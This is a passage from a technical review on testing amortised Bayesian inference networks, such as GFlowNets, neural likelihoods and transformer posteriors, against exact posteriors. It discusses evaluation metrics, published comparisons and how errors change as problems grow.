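At that size one can also compare *marginals*, such as the probability that a particular arrow is present. Whitammer and colleagues use the root-mean-square error over all pairs of nodes. In the lawn example, the exact probability of rain is 0.605 and the faulty GFlowNet gives 0.542. The error in a marginal cannot exceed the total variation, but every marginal can be correct even when the joint distribution is wrong. Suppose two arrows are either both present or both absent, with probability one half each. A network that includes each arrow independently with probability one half gets both marginals right but has a total variation of 0.5. Averaging over pairs can also make a large error in one marginal look small. With 20 nodes there are 380 possible arrows, so if the network's probability is off by 0.5 for one arrow and exact for the rest, the root-mean-square error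 is only 0.026.

Agarwal and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, as their main score. Because different distributions can have the same entropy, they also check the divergence. For example, reversing the four target probabilities to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 leaves the entropy unchanged but gives a total variation of 0.4.

When GFlowNet researchers cannot compute Z, they often check whether the network's probabilities rise with the reward on objects held out from training. For a perfect sampler, a plot of log probability against log reward is a straight line of slope 1. Many papers report only the correlation, which can be perfect at any positive slope. Shen, Bengio and colleagues object to a similar rank correlation for this reason in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), and cite an earlier molecule experiment whose fitted slope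 was 0.58. At that slope, an object with 1,000 times the reward of another appears only about 55 times as often.

### The mean-reward accuracy score

Shen and colleagues introduced a check that only requires comparing the average reward of the samples with the exact average. For a correct sampler, the exact average is the sum of R² divided by Z, where R is each object's reward and Z is the sum of the rewards. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 30 / 10 = 3. They wanted to detect a common fault, which is returning too many low-reward objects. An untrained GFlowNet does this because it spreads its probability widely, and in their experiments the average often stayed below the target even after long training.

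Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search GFlowNets*, turn the comparison into a percentage and call it accuracy:

accuracy = 100 × min(sampler's average reward / target average reward, 1).

The sampler that always returns the first object has an average of 4, so its ratio is 4/3, which the formula caps at 1, and the score is 100. The sampler that returns every object equally often has an average of 2.5 and scores 83, although its total variation is a third of the first sampler's. Removing the cap would not fix the problem, because a sampler that always returned the second object would have an average of 3 and still score 100, with a total variation of 0.7.

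A low score therefore shows that something is wrong, as Shen and colleagues intended, but a high score is little evidence that the network has learned the target. Da Silva and colleagues demonstrate this by removing the constraint that ties the final flows to the rewards from two GFlowNet variants. They prove that without it, such a network can reach zero loss and still sample from the wrong distribution. Both variants scored 100 on generating sets and on generating bags, which are sets with repeats. A standard GFlowNet, which learned the target accurately, scored 94 on sets and 81 on bags. Da Silva and colleagues also suspect that some experiments in the papers that introduced the variants omitted the constraint.

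The cap's effect is visible in published results. Kim and colleagues report that their main method scored 100.00, with no variation over three training runs, on each of two molecule tasks. If the sampler were exactly right, its measured average would fall slightly below the target by chance in about half the runs, and those runs would score below 100. All six runs would score 100 only about one time in 64. The averages were probably above the target, which would mean that the method returned high-reward objects too often. This may be useful when searching for drugs, but it is an error when the goal is to sample from a posterior.

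Shen and colleagues also compare the whole distribution of rewards, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, a standard test of whether samples fit a given distribution. They acknowledge that this comparison still depends only on rewards. For example, on the ring of four magnets, the configurations with all variables at +1 and all at −1 have the same weight, so a sampler that returned the first twice as often as it should, and never the second, would still match the distribution of rewards exactly.

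Da Silva and colleagues propose a substitute for total variation that takes less computation and still compares the probabilities of individual objects. They draw small subsets of objects, rescale p and q to sum to one within each subset, and average the total variation over subsets. For the first and fourth objects, for example, the exact split is 0.8 to 0.2, while the sampler that returns every object with equal probability gives 0.5 to 0.5, so the total variation is 0.3. The average over all six pairs is 0.18, close to the total variation of 0.20 over all four objects. On two larger tasks, the substitute's rank correlation with total variation was 0.99 and 0.90, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

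The substitute depends on where the subsets come from. In practice, da Silva and colleagues use batches of objects that a fixed policy generates. If this policy never generates objects from some family, the subsets will not contain them, and a network that misses the same family can score close to zero.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected training loss to the mismatch in the final distribution, but the loss cannot replace the exact comparison. The effect of a local error depends on how it spreads as well as on its size. Da Silva and colleagues work this out for a branching tree in which all the final objects should be equally probable. Suppose there are ten levels of two-way branches and a surplus of 10 per cent enters one of the first two branches. The total variation is 0.045 if the surplus spreads evenly over the 512 objects below, and 0.091 if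 it all ends up at one object.

### Errors that cancel

A likelihood network can be wrong by a constant factor and still give the right posterior over parameters. Suppose it halves both likelihoods in the lawn example, from 0.92 to 0.46 for rain and from 0.20 to 0.10 for no rain. The weights fall to 0.115 and 0.075, and their sum Z falls to 0.19. Dividing each weight by Z gives 0.61 and 0.39, as before. The network has added the same constant c to every log-likelihood, so the factor eᶜ appears in each weight and in Z, and it cancels.

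We can also treat the rain-and-sprinkler account as one theory and compare it with a rival in which the neighbour's hose is leaking. If the first theory gives wet grass a probability of 0.38, the rival gives it 0.40, and both have the same prior, the exact posterior probability of the first theory is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.40), or 0.49. If the network halves all the likelihoods under the first theory but not under the rival, this becomes 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.40), or 0.32. A check on the posterior for rain would not reveal the error, because that posterior is still correct.

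The error would cancel again if the network halved the rival theory's likelihood too, because the odds are affected only by the difference between the two theories' errors in log-likelihood. The bias that Bengio and colleagues expect against computationally demanding theories would not cancel, because it differs from one theory to another. A researcher using a network to compare theories should therefore check the log marginal likelihoods themselves. If each is within 0.05 of its exact value, the odds between any two theories are off by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. She should also measure the error for the whole data set, because small errors on single observations add up.

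### Averages, worst cases and the number of tests

All the measures so far describe a single instance. An amortised network is used on many, and most studies report an average over them. An average total variation of 0.02 over 2,000 test instances could come from an error of 0.02 on every instance, or from an error of 0.5 on 80 instances and none on the others. The share of instances with an error above a given level cannot exceed the average divided by that level, so at most 20 per cent of these instances can have an error above 0.1. Calibration tests, which need no exact reference, usually average over instances too.

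It is more informative to publish the largest errors as well, and to look for what those instances have in common. Agarwal and colleagues do some of this by splitting one of their tasks in two, so that hard and easy predictions are not averaged together. The average divergence was 0.0008 when the network had to predict the partner of a new symbol, and below 0.000001 when the symbol had already appeared in the sequence and the network could look up the answer.

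The largest error in a test set may be smaller than the largest error overall. An error counts as large here if the total variation distance exceeds 0.1, and r is the unknown share of instances with large errors. The chance that n random instances include no large errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. If a test finds no large errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on r is the value that makes this chance 0.05, which is roughly 3/n.

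| Test instances, none with a large error | Highest compatible rate of large errors |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Whitammer and colleagues repeated their graph experiments with 20 random seeds for each number of nodes. Even if all 20 runs had been perfect, the true failure rate could be as high as one in seven, at the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. A test on 2,000 instances lowers that limit to 0.15 per cent if there are no large errors, or 0.24 per cent if there is one. A guardrail with an error rate of 0.15 per cent would still make 1,500 large errors in a million decisions.

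These limits assume that the test instances are independent random draws from the same source as the instances the network will be applied to. A researcher can find errors faster by picking instances she expects to be difficult, such as data near the edge of what the simulator produces. The share of failures among them does not estimate the overall failure rate, so she needs a random set as well. If she retrains the network on the failures, she needs a fresh random set to measure the new rate.

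## What comparisons with exact answers have found

### Likelihoods with the right peak and the wrong width

Gaussian processes have an exact likelihood formula, so they are a convenient test case for networks intended for models without one. Walchessen, Lenzi and Kuusela (2023) ran this test on simulated spatial data in *Neural Likelihood Surfaces for Spatial Processes with Computationally Intensive or Intractable Likelihoods*. Each data set was a 25 × 25 grid of values. The model's two unknown parameters were the variance of the values and a length scale, which controls how far apart two points can be and still have similar values.

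Their network is a classifier and does not output a density. They simulated fields under many parameter settings and paired each field with the setting that produced it. They then shuffled the settings among the fields to get mismatched pairs, and trained the network to output the probability h that a pair is genuine. With equal numbers of genuine and mismatched pairs, the ideal classifier satisfies

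h / (1 − h) = p(field | parameters) / p(field).

The denominator does not depend on the parameters, so for any one field the odds are the likelihood multiplied by an unknown constant. In the lawn example, the ideal classifier would give "rain, wet grass" a probability of 0.708 (odds of 2.42) and "no rain, wet grass" a probability of 0.345 (odds of 0.526). The first odds are 4.6 times the second, which matches the ratio of the exact likelihoods, 0.92 and 0.20. The classifier can therefore compare parameter values within a model, but it cannot supply the model's marginal likelihood because the constant is unknown.

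Walchessen and colleagues trained a neural likelihood on 1.5 million fields simulated from 3,000 parameter settings. They tested it on 16,200 new fields from 81 settings, evaluating both the exact and the neural likelihood at 1,600 points for each field. Both parameters ranged from 0 to 2 in the test, but training extended the range to 2.5 to reduce errors at the upper edge.

The parameter values that maximised the neural likelihood were comparable to the exact estimates throughout the range, but they scattered more around the true values.

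The network's uncertainty estimates were less accurate. A 95 per cent confidence region here contains all parameter values whose log-likelihood is within about 3 of the maximum. The neural likelihood fell too steeply from its peak, so before any correction the network's regions averaged 60 per cent of the exact area and contained the true parameters only 80 per cent of the time.

Walchessen and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which uses a separate set of simulations to fit a straight line from the classifier's log-odds to better calibrated log-odds. Since the log-odds equal the log-likelihood plus a constant, the correction multiplies every log-likelihood by the same number. This can widen the region around a peak without moving the peak. The average area of the regions doubled, to 120 per cent of the exact area, which suggests that the multiplier was about one half. Coverage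 rose to about 93 per cent.

Comparison with the exact reference shows that the regions were a fifth too large. Checking coverage alone would have missed this, because 93 per cent is nearly perfect. Under the usual large-sample approximation, a region with the right centre and 20 per cent more area should contain the truth about 97 per cent of the time. The extra scatter in the peaks probably explains the shortfall, since a region that is too large can still miss the truth if its centre is off, and a single multiplier cannot correct the centre.

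The network was also faster, taking 2.3 seconds to evaluate the 1,600 points for one field, compared with 72 seconds for the exact formula. But the exact calculation needs only 40 matrix factorisations, one for each length scale, because the variance parameter just multiplies the covariance matrix by a constant. If the 72 seconds includes a factorisation for every point, the exact time could fall to around two seconds. The network's advantage is clearer for models that have no usable formula. Walchessen and colleagues also studied one of these, the Brown–Resnick process for spatial extremes, where they could compare the network only with another approximation.

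### Probabilities of arrows in a graph

In an early comparison on graphs, Deleu and colleagues (2022) enumerated all 29,281 directed acyclic graphs on five nodes. They generated 20 random Bayesian networks, drew 100 observations from each and trained a GFlowNet on the posterior for each data set. They used graphs sampled from each GFlowNet to estimate the probabilities that an arrow runs from one variable to another, that a path of arrows does, and that one variable is in another's Markov blanket. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once their values are known, the remaining variables provide no further information about it.

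All three kinds of probability correlated strongly with the exact values. This is good evidence that the GFlowNet learned the main features of the posterior, but a correlation can be perfect even if all the probabilities are too close to one half. The comparison also used summaries of the posterior rather than the probabilities of individual graphs. Later GFlowNet studies, including those by Whitammer and colleagues and by da Silva and colleagues, compared whole distributions.

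A second experiment by Deleu and colleagues gave a less favourable result. It used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, taken under nine experimental conditions, six of which used a chemical to disturb a particular protein. Eaton and Murphy had already used dynamic programming to compute the exact posterior probability of every arrow. Deleu and colleagues compared the methods by how well they recovered a 17-arrow reference graph proposed by biologists. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen arrow from the reference graph receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen one outside it.

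| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.816 |
| GFlowNet | 0.700 |
| Simple MCMC over graphs | 0.665 |
| Random guessing | 0.500 |

The GFlowNet improved on random guessing by a little under two thirds as much as the exact posterior did, so the measurements contain considerably more information about the arrows than the GFlowNet recovered. Without the exact posterior in the first row, the table would show only that the GFlowNet was the better of the two methods.

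The score measures agreement with the biologists' graph, which Deleu and colleagues acknowledge may be an incomplete description of the cells. An inaccurate posterior could therefore score higher than the exact one by luck, although they treat the exact score as an upper limit for any approximation. Some of the gap between the exact score and the GFlowNet's could also come from the prior, since certain dynamic programs give more prior weight to graphs that fit many orderings of the variables. The gap suggests that the GFlowNet's posterior differs from the exact one, but it does not measure by how much.

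The amount of data may be part of the explanation. More observations usually concentrate the posterior on fewer graphs and increase the differences between graphs' log-rewards, so the network has to learn a sharper distribution. The five-node test used 100 observations per data set, and Deleu and colleagues say that their method may have difficulty with larger data sets.

They also ran the methods on 853 measurements from the first condition alone, without an exact score. All seven methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none did much better than guessing. This could mean that the measurements contain little information about the arrows, or that all seven methods failed to extract the information that was there. An exact calculation would help to distinguish these explanations, and it would take little computation, since n3ⁿ is only about 1.9 million for 11 variables.

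### Which variables affect an outcome

A more recent comparison covers variable selection, in which a researcher has measured many variables and wants to know which ones affect an outcome. Each subset of the variables is a hypothesis, and a variable's *inclusion probability* is the total posterior probability of the subsets that contain it. Luo (2026), in *SelectPFN*, trained a transformer that takes a whole data table and outputs these probabilities in a single pass.

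To check it, Luo generated 2,000 tasks with 6 to 12 variables and 50 to 300 observations each. The outcome was a function of the active variables, drawn from a Gaussian process, plus noise. For a given subset of variables, the marginal likelihood has a closed form once the length scale, signal variance and noise variance are fixed. Luo's prior allowed only three values for each, so summing over the 27 combinations is exact. A task with 12 variables has 4,096 subsets and therefore needs about 110,000 evaluations of the formula.

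Luo trained networks specifically for this test, on tasks from the same prior. The main SelectPFN model learned from a much broader mixture of functions, for which no exact posterior is available. In the table, a variable counts as selected if its inclusion probability is above one half, and as a near-tie if its exact inclusion probability is within 0.1 of one half.

| Network | Mean error in inclusion probability | Tasks with the same selected set | Same, excluding tasks with near-ties | Same set if the errors were shuffled |
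|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 25,000 training steps | 0.047 | 78.0% | 87.5% | 83.2% |
| Smaller, 100,000 training steps | 0.037 | 82.0% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Larger, 80,000 training steps | 0.028 | 84.6% | 94.2% | 88.4% |

More training reduced the error, and the larger network reduced it further. Predictions of new outcomes also improved. The gap in average log loss between the network and the exact posterior fell from 0.036 to 0.024 and then to 0.016.

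The network and the exact posterior agreed on 95.8 per cent of individual variables. If the disagreements were independent, the whole selected set would match on about 68 per cent of tasks. It matched more often than that, so the disagreements were clustered, with an average of more than two in each task that had any. Correlation between variables may be one cause, because a network that selects one variable in place of a similar one makes two errors at once.

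Agreement on the whole set also fell as the number of truly active variables grew. Luo argues that this measure exaggerates the problem, because near-ties account for 44 per cent of the disagreements but only 5 per cent of the variables. If the exact probability is 0.52 and the network's is 0.48, the choice hardly matters. On average, the larger network would misclassify about one more variable in a hundred than the exact posterior. This is a reasonable defence of the network as a tool for selecting variables, but the other 56 per cent of disagreements concern variables for which the exact posterior gave one choice a probability of at least 60 per cent.

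The last column of the table comes from a control in which Luo shuffled the sizes of the network's errors among the variables in each task, gave them random signs and added them to the exact probabilities. For the larger network, the selected set would then have matched on 88.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 84.6 per cent for the network's actual errors. The actual errors therefore change the selection more often than their average size suggests. They may be largest on the variables with the most uncertain posterior, where a small shift is enough to change the selection.

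Luo also ran DART, a conventional method based on regression trees, on the same tasks. Its mean error was 0.335, and it selected the same set as the exact posterior on only 15.6 per cent of tasks. The comparison favours the network, which was trained on the prior that generated the tasks, while DART uses a different one. The results therefore reflect the benefit of the correct prior as well as the quality of the network's inference.

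The network outputs a separate inclusion probability for each variable, and Luo forms subsets by sampling the variables independently, so the subsets can be wrong even if every inclusion probability is right. Luo suggests replacing the part of the network that outputs these probabilities with one that selects variables in sequence.

In one case, comparison with the exact posterior showed that a network's apparent miscalibration was correct behaviour. Luo tested the calibration of the main model on 10,000 new tasks by checking how often variables with a given inclusion probability were really active. The average discrepancy was 0.0005 overall, but when Luo grouped the tasks by their true number of active variables, it reached 0.18 in tasks with none. On tasks small enough for exact computation, the exact posterior also looked miscalibrated when grouped this way. If no variable is active, any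 inclusion probability above zero is too high, but the data rarely rule out every variable completely. Without the exact reference, a researcher might have tried to train this behaviour away and made the network worse.

### Predictions after each new observation

Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether small transformers can update a posterior as observations arrive. In one task, a secret code matches 20 symbols with 20 partners, and the network is given some of the pairs and predicts the partner of another symbol. After five pairs, a new symbol has 15 possible partners, each with an exact posterior probability of 1/15. Over 2,000 new codes, the entropy of the network's predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits, compared with a starting entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits.

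There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many for the network to have memorised. It does not need to keep track of them either, because the correct answer gives every unused partner equal probability, which requires only a record of the used ones. Symmetry simplifies this task much as it reduces an enormous sum to a short one for the forty variables that all interact with equal strength. A good result shows that the network has learned the equal-probability rule, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform on problems where the hypotheses have to be weighed one by one.

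Comparing entropies also makes the match look closer than it is. Suppose ten equally likely partners remain, and the network gives five of them 0.105 each and the other five 0.095. The total variation distance is 0.025, but the entropy is wrong by only about 0.002 bits, because entropy is at its maximum when the probabilities are equal and small deviations barely change it. Agarwal and colleagues report a total variation of 0.027 for new symbols, so the network typically moved almost 3 per cent of the probability to the wrong partners.

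Some of the published figures need to be treated with caution. The two averages for new symbols conflict in the same way as those for hidden Markov models. The reported divergence implies a total variation of at most 0.020, but the reported total variation is 0.027. Agarwal and colleagues also describe the entropy error of 0.003 bits as smaller than single-precision rounding error, but it is thousands of times larger. These problems don't change the conclusion that the network is close to the exact posterior, but they make it uncertain how close.

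Each sequence in the hidden Markov task gives the probabilities of a new five-state model and then the observations. The forward algorithm gives the exact answer. On sequences as long as those used in training, the transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. Elsewhere in the same paper, a transformer with almost the same number of parameters had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they optimised the first network for the task and used the second for a fair comparison with other designs. If this explains the difference, accuracy depends heavily on choices made in training. Without an exact answer, a researcher could have difficulty telling whether her network was as accurate as the first or only as accurate as the second.

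The comparison between designs gives the most informative result of the study. The table shows the average entropy error in bits.

| Type of network | Secret code | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. Mamba, a newer design, does the same but gives the current input more control over what stays in memory. The LSTM was about as accurate as the transformer on the secret codes, but on hidden Markov models it was no better than the plain feedforward network, which had failed at both tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the code requires only a growing record of used partners, while a hidden Markov model requires the network to recalculate its whole belief at every step using the transition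 probabilities. They add that a different training procedure might have narrowed the gap.

A near-exact posterior on one kind of problem is weak evidence about another kind, even when both are small. Agarwal and colleagues similarly limit their claim to eliminating hypotheses and tracking hidden states. They do not extend it to Bayesian model selection in general, which is closer to what a system that scores scientific theories would have to do.

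Another test used a continuous problem, a linear regression with three unknown weights and six observations. The exact prediction is a Gaussian distribution, which the transformer approximated with probabilities for 41 intervals. Its average divergence from the exact answer was 0.034, around 300 times the figure for hidden Markov models. A divergence of that size allows a total variation of up to 0.13. The feedforward network's divergence was 0.22, so the transformer had still learned much of the correct calculation.

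Reuter and co-authors, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, applied transformers to a wider range of statistical models, including generalised linear models and models with latent factors. Most of these models have no closed-form posterior, so the reference posterior is itself an estimate from Monte Carlo simulation.

### What the networks get right first

In these studies, the networks recovered simple summaries more accurately than the full distribution. Walchessen and colleagues' neural likelihood located the peak accurately even before its width was corrected. Luo's networks matched the exact posterior for far more single variables than complete sets of variables. For the secret codes, the estimated entropy was closer to its exact value than the probabilities used to compute it were to theirs.

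Part of this pattern comes from the measures, since a complete set is wrong if any one of its variables is wrong. There is also some direct evidence about the order of learning. Agarwal and colleagues compared the same secret-code network after 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. Most of the improvement was in predictions late in the sequences, when few partners remained. The parts of the network that select which earlier symbols to use hardly changed between the two points, while its representation of the remaining uncertainty became more precise. The network seems to have learned where to find the relevant information before it learned to turn that information into accurate probabilities.

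The order in which networks learn summaries matters because many common scores depend mainly on the ones learned early. A researcher who judged the neural likelihood by its point estimates would not have noticed that its confidence regions were 40 per cent too small. Multiplying the likelihoods of independent fields would not have removed this error, because if each field's log-likelihood is too steep by the same factor, their sum is too steep by that factor as well.

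### How closely the tests resembled the training

The next table shows what was new to the network in each comparison.

| Study | Exact reference | Size of the tested problem | What was new to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walchessen and colleagues | Closed form | 625 locations, 2 parameters | New data from within the training range |
| Deleu and colleagues | Enumeration | 5 nodes | Nothing: each GFlowNet was tested on its own training target |
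| Luo | Enumeration and closed form | 6 to 12 variables | New data sets from the training prior |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Closed form and forward algorithm | 20 symbols; 5 hidden states | New codes and models from the training generator |

The five-node GFlowNet test checks only whether a network can fit one known posterior. With 29,281 graphs, training may well have visited most of those with appreciable probability, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on graphs the network has never scored. The other three studies are harder tests because the network must handle data it has not seen. But the new instances came from the same source as the training ones, so the results support a claim about typical instances from that source and don't show what happens on rare ones.

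A separate experiment by Luo provides some evidence on rare instances. The outcome depended in part on the sine of the product of two variables. Neither variable is associated with the outcome on its own, so a method has to consider them together to detect them. Luo trained nine networks on mixtures of functions. The mixtures differed only in the share of functions in which variables act purely through such interactions. The test used 50 variables, and the figures below are for 800 observations with a signal variance five times that of the noise.

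| Share of interaction-only functions in training | How often the network selected the two variables |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 3% | 12% |
| 12% | 57% |
| 30% | 82% |

The networks selected irrelevant variables at about the same low rate, 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, whatever the share. Some of the networks missed two of the relevant variables almost every time, which a check for false selections alone would not have revealed.

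An overall accuracy score could hide this too. In a related comparison, Luo removed the interaction-only functions and some functions with weak effects from the main model's training. The score for ranking relevant variables above irrelevant ones, averaged over all test designs, fell only from 0.754 to 0.728, but the selection rate for the two interacting variables at 800 observations fell from 36 to 6 per cent.

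A low selection rate is not necessarily an error in the network. If interactions are rare under the prior, the exact posterior should also require more evidence to include them. Luo measured evidence as the number of observations multiplied by the variance that only the variable in question can explain, divided by the noise variance. Luo calculated that, under certain assumptions, the evidence required for the exact posterior to include a relevant variable half the time grows in proportion to log(1/ω), where ω is the prior weight of the functions that use the variable correctly. Dividing an already small ω by ten should therefore add a roughly constant amount to the evidence required.

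Luo checked this by enumeration on a problem with six variables and 304 possible structures. As the prior weight fell from about 2 per cent to about one in 800,000, the required evidence less than doubled, from 29 to 55.

The trained networks needed much more evidence. When the share of interaction-only functions fell from 30 to 12 per cent, the required evidence rose from between 275 and 394, depending on the training run, to between 536 and 622. At 3 per cent and below, it exceeded the largest amount Luo tested. The two experiments use different priors and numbers of variables, so their absolute figures are not comparable, but the networks' requirement clearly grew faster than the logarithmic rule predicts. Luo attributes this to the network also having to learn to recognise each kind of structure from its training examples, which it does less well for rare kinds. The exact posterior needs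 more evidence for a rare structure only because the prior gives that structure a low probability, and the network's own error adds to this requirement.

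## When accuracy on small problems carries over to larger ones

### Testing a method and testing a network

Suppose a researcher trains a GFlowNet on a five-node posterior, and it matches the exact answer. She then trains another on 50 nodes, where she has no exact answer. The five-node result is evidence that the training method works, but the 50-node network has different, unchecked weights. To test the 50-node network, she has to run its weights on problems of several sizes, including some small enough to solve exactly.

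Most studies that vary problem size test the method rather than a single trained network. Whitammer and colleagues compared GFlowNets with exact posteriors on three, four and five nodes, but trained a separate network for each posterior. Malek and colleagues did the same with up to 13 nodes. Luo's study of variable selection comes closer to testing a network because it used one set of weights for every task from 6 to 12 variables, although the test tasks came from the same prior as the training tasks. Shreshtth and colleagues used the same weights for different numbers of observations, but did not compare the results with exact posteriors.

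The distinction also affects how much evidence a study provides. If the claim is about a method, each training run counts as one independent test, so 20 networks give 20 tests, however many graphs each one covers. If the claim is about a single network, every new instance counts as a test.

### More variables

The ring of magnets has an exact formula for Z at every size, which makes it convenient for seeing how errors change as a problem grows. With J = 1, a ring of n magnets has Z = 3.086ⁿ + 2.350ⁿ. The table gives the errors in log Z for three hypothetical estimators. One leaves out the smaller term, another overestimates log Z by 0.01 for each variable, and the third makes both mistakes.

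| Variables | Omits the smaller term | Adds 0.01 per variable | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.29 | +0.04 | −0.25 |
| 9 | −0.083 | +0.09 | +0.007 |
| 40 | −0.00002 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | +10 | +10 |

The ring of four is the hardest test for the estimator that omits the smaller term, because the ratio of that term to the larger one is 0.76ⁿ, which soon becomes negligible as the ring grows. The other estimator's error accumulates with each variable, so it is most accurate on the ring of four and overestimates Z by a factor of 22,000 at a thousand variables.

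The last column is the most worrying because the estimator's two mistakes happen to cancel at about nine variables. A researcher who tested it on rings of four to nine variables would see the size of the error shrink at every step, from 0.25 to 0.007, and might expect it to keep shrinking. She could detect the cancellation by checking the sign of the error, which changes between eight and nine variables.

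Errors accumulate more slowly than this if they are independent across variables and random in sign. The typical total then grows with the square root of n, so errors of 0.01 per variable would add up to about 0.3 for a thousand variables instead of 10. This is a reason to check whether errors on small instances tend to have the same sign.

An estimated posterior over whole configurations can become less accurate as the number of variables grows, even when every marginal stays equally accurate. Suppose the variables are independent and each should equal +1 with probability 0.50, but the network gives 0.51. Every marginal is off by 0.01 regardless of the number of variables, but the total variation distance between the true and estimated joint distributions grows from 0.015 for 4 variables to 0.05 for 40 and 0.25 for 1,000.

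### More observations

A problem can also grow because there are more data. Errors in the log-likelihood of each observation add up, but so does the evidence from the data, and whether accuracy carries over depends on which grows faster.

Suppose two theories have equal priors, and the correct theory's log-likelihood exceeds its rival's by 0.005 per observation, but the network underestimates this difference by 0.01 per observation. After ten observations, the exact posterior probability of the correct theory is 0.51 and the network gives 0.49, a difference few people would worry about. After a thousand, the exact probability is 0.993 and the network gives 0.007. If the correct theory's advantage were 0.05 per observation, the same error would only mean that the network needed more observations to become equally confident in the correct theory. So an exact check on ten observations should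 report the error in log-likelihood per observation and compare it with the per-observation differences in log-likelihood between the theories the network will have to tell apart.

A similar problem arises with parameters, because the posterior gets narrower as data accumulate. If it rains on about half of all nights, the posterior for the chance of rain has a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 nights and 0.005 after 10,000. If a network gets the width right but puts the centre 0.01 too high, its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value about 94 per cent of the time with 100 nights, but only 48 per cent with 10,000.

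Shreshtth and colleagues tested the same trained networks with more observations. They fixed the true coefficients of a regression, generated many data sets and measured how much each network's estimates varied between them. The spread fell steadily as the data sets grew, as it should. But this measure ignores any constant error, so a network that always returned the same wrong coefficients would have a spread of zero.

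Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, prove how many simulations a network needs as the number of observations n grows. They assume that the network receives summaries of the data, such as averages, instead of the raw observations. Let d be the number of parameters plus the number of summaries, and let β measure how smoothly the posterior changes with the parameters and the summaries. With N simulations, the network's error shrinks roughly as

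N^(−β/(2β + d)).

The posterior's width shrinks as 1/√n. For the network's error to be no larger than that width, N has to grow at least as fast as

n^(1 + d/(2β)),

multiplied by a power of log n. Frazier and colleagues prove that a posterior network then concentrates around the correct parameter values at the usual rate, and that a likelihood network needs the same order of simulations.

For five parameters, ten summaries, β = 10 and a thousand observations, Frazier and colleagues give a figure of 178,000 simulations. This leaves out the logarithmic factor and an unknown constant, so it shows a rate of growth and is not a reliable budget. In this example, the number of simulations grows as the number of observations to the power 1.75, so ten times as many observations would require about 56 times as many simulations, each ten times as long. They observe that most applications use a few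 thousand simulations whatever the problem. A budget large enough to pass an exact check on 100 observations may be far too small for 5,000.

The test used two models, with new networks trained for each number of observations. One model describes particles that weaken steel, and the other is a flexible distribution whose skewness is hard to estimate. The table shows how often the networks' 80 per cent intervals contained the true parameter. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so it is uncertain by about four percentage points.

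| Observations n | Steel, n simulations | Steel, n² simulations | Skewness, n simulations | Skewness, n² simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 70% | 58% |
| 500 | 97% | 82% | 58% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 81% | 100% | 89% |

In the steel model, n² simulations were enough at every size. In the skewness model, the intervals contained the true value too rarely at 100 observations and too often at 5,000, even with 25 million simulations. A researcher who checked only the smallest case would have concluded that the network was overconfident, and might have widened intervals that were already too wide at the larger sizes. Frazier and colleagues attribute the skewness model's greater difficulty to its higher dimension (d = 11, compared with 7 in the steel model).

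The theorem depends on two conditions that may fail in practice. The first is that the network learns as fast as any method could, and Frazier and colleagues know of no proof of this for the networks in common use. The second is that the model can produce data like the observed data. They tested the second condition on a time-series model whose variance should be at least 1 in large samples. More simulations brought the network closer to the exact posterior when they set the observed variance to 0.99, but did not help when they set it to 0.01.

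### What happened when the problems grew

Whitammer and colleagues compared five ways of training on graphs of three, four and five nodes. Three are GFlowNet objectives, and two minimise KL(q‖p), labelled "reverse KL" in the table. "On-policy" training uses the graphs the network currently tends to build, while "off-policy" training also explores others. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior.

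| Training method | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Modified detailed balance | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

Whitammer and colleagues describe all five methods as accurate on three nodes. That is generous for three of them, since a divergence of 0.022 means a total variation distance between 0.03 and 0.21. The three-node results also did not predict the results on larger graphs. Off-policy reverse KL was slightly better than both on-policy methods on three nodes, but it was by far the worst method on four. On five nodes, if the figures use natural logarithms, its divergence was close to the maximum of 0.693, which means its distribution over graphs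 barely overlapped with the exact posterior.

The two best methods stayed accurate, with a total variation of at most about 0.03 on five nodes. But the divergence for off-policy trajectory balance rose by a factor of about 25 from three nodes to four, and about 58 from four to five. Another increase of that size would bring it to 0.03 on six nodes. Three points are too few for a forecast, and longer training might have reduced the divergence, so repeating the comparison on six nodes, where enumeration is still quick, would be useful.

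Malek and colleagues then compared three GFlowNet methods on larger graphs. One used plain on-policy training, and the other two each added a second GFlowNet to help the main one explore. Their own method, loss-guided training, uses the second network to search for routes where the main network's loss is high. They report that no method was consistently better on graphs of five to eight nodes, but that theirs had a clear advantage from nine nodes upwards.

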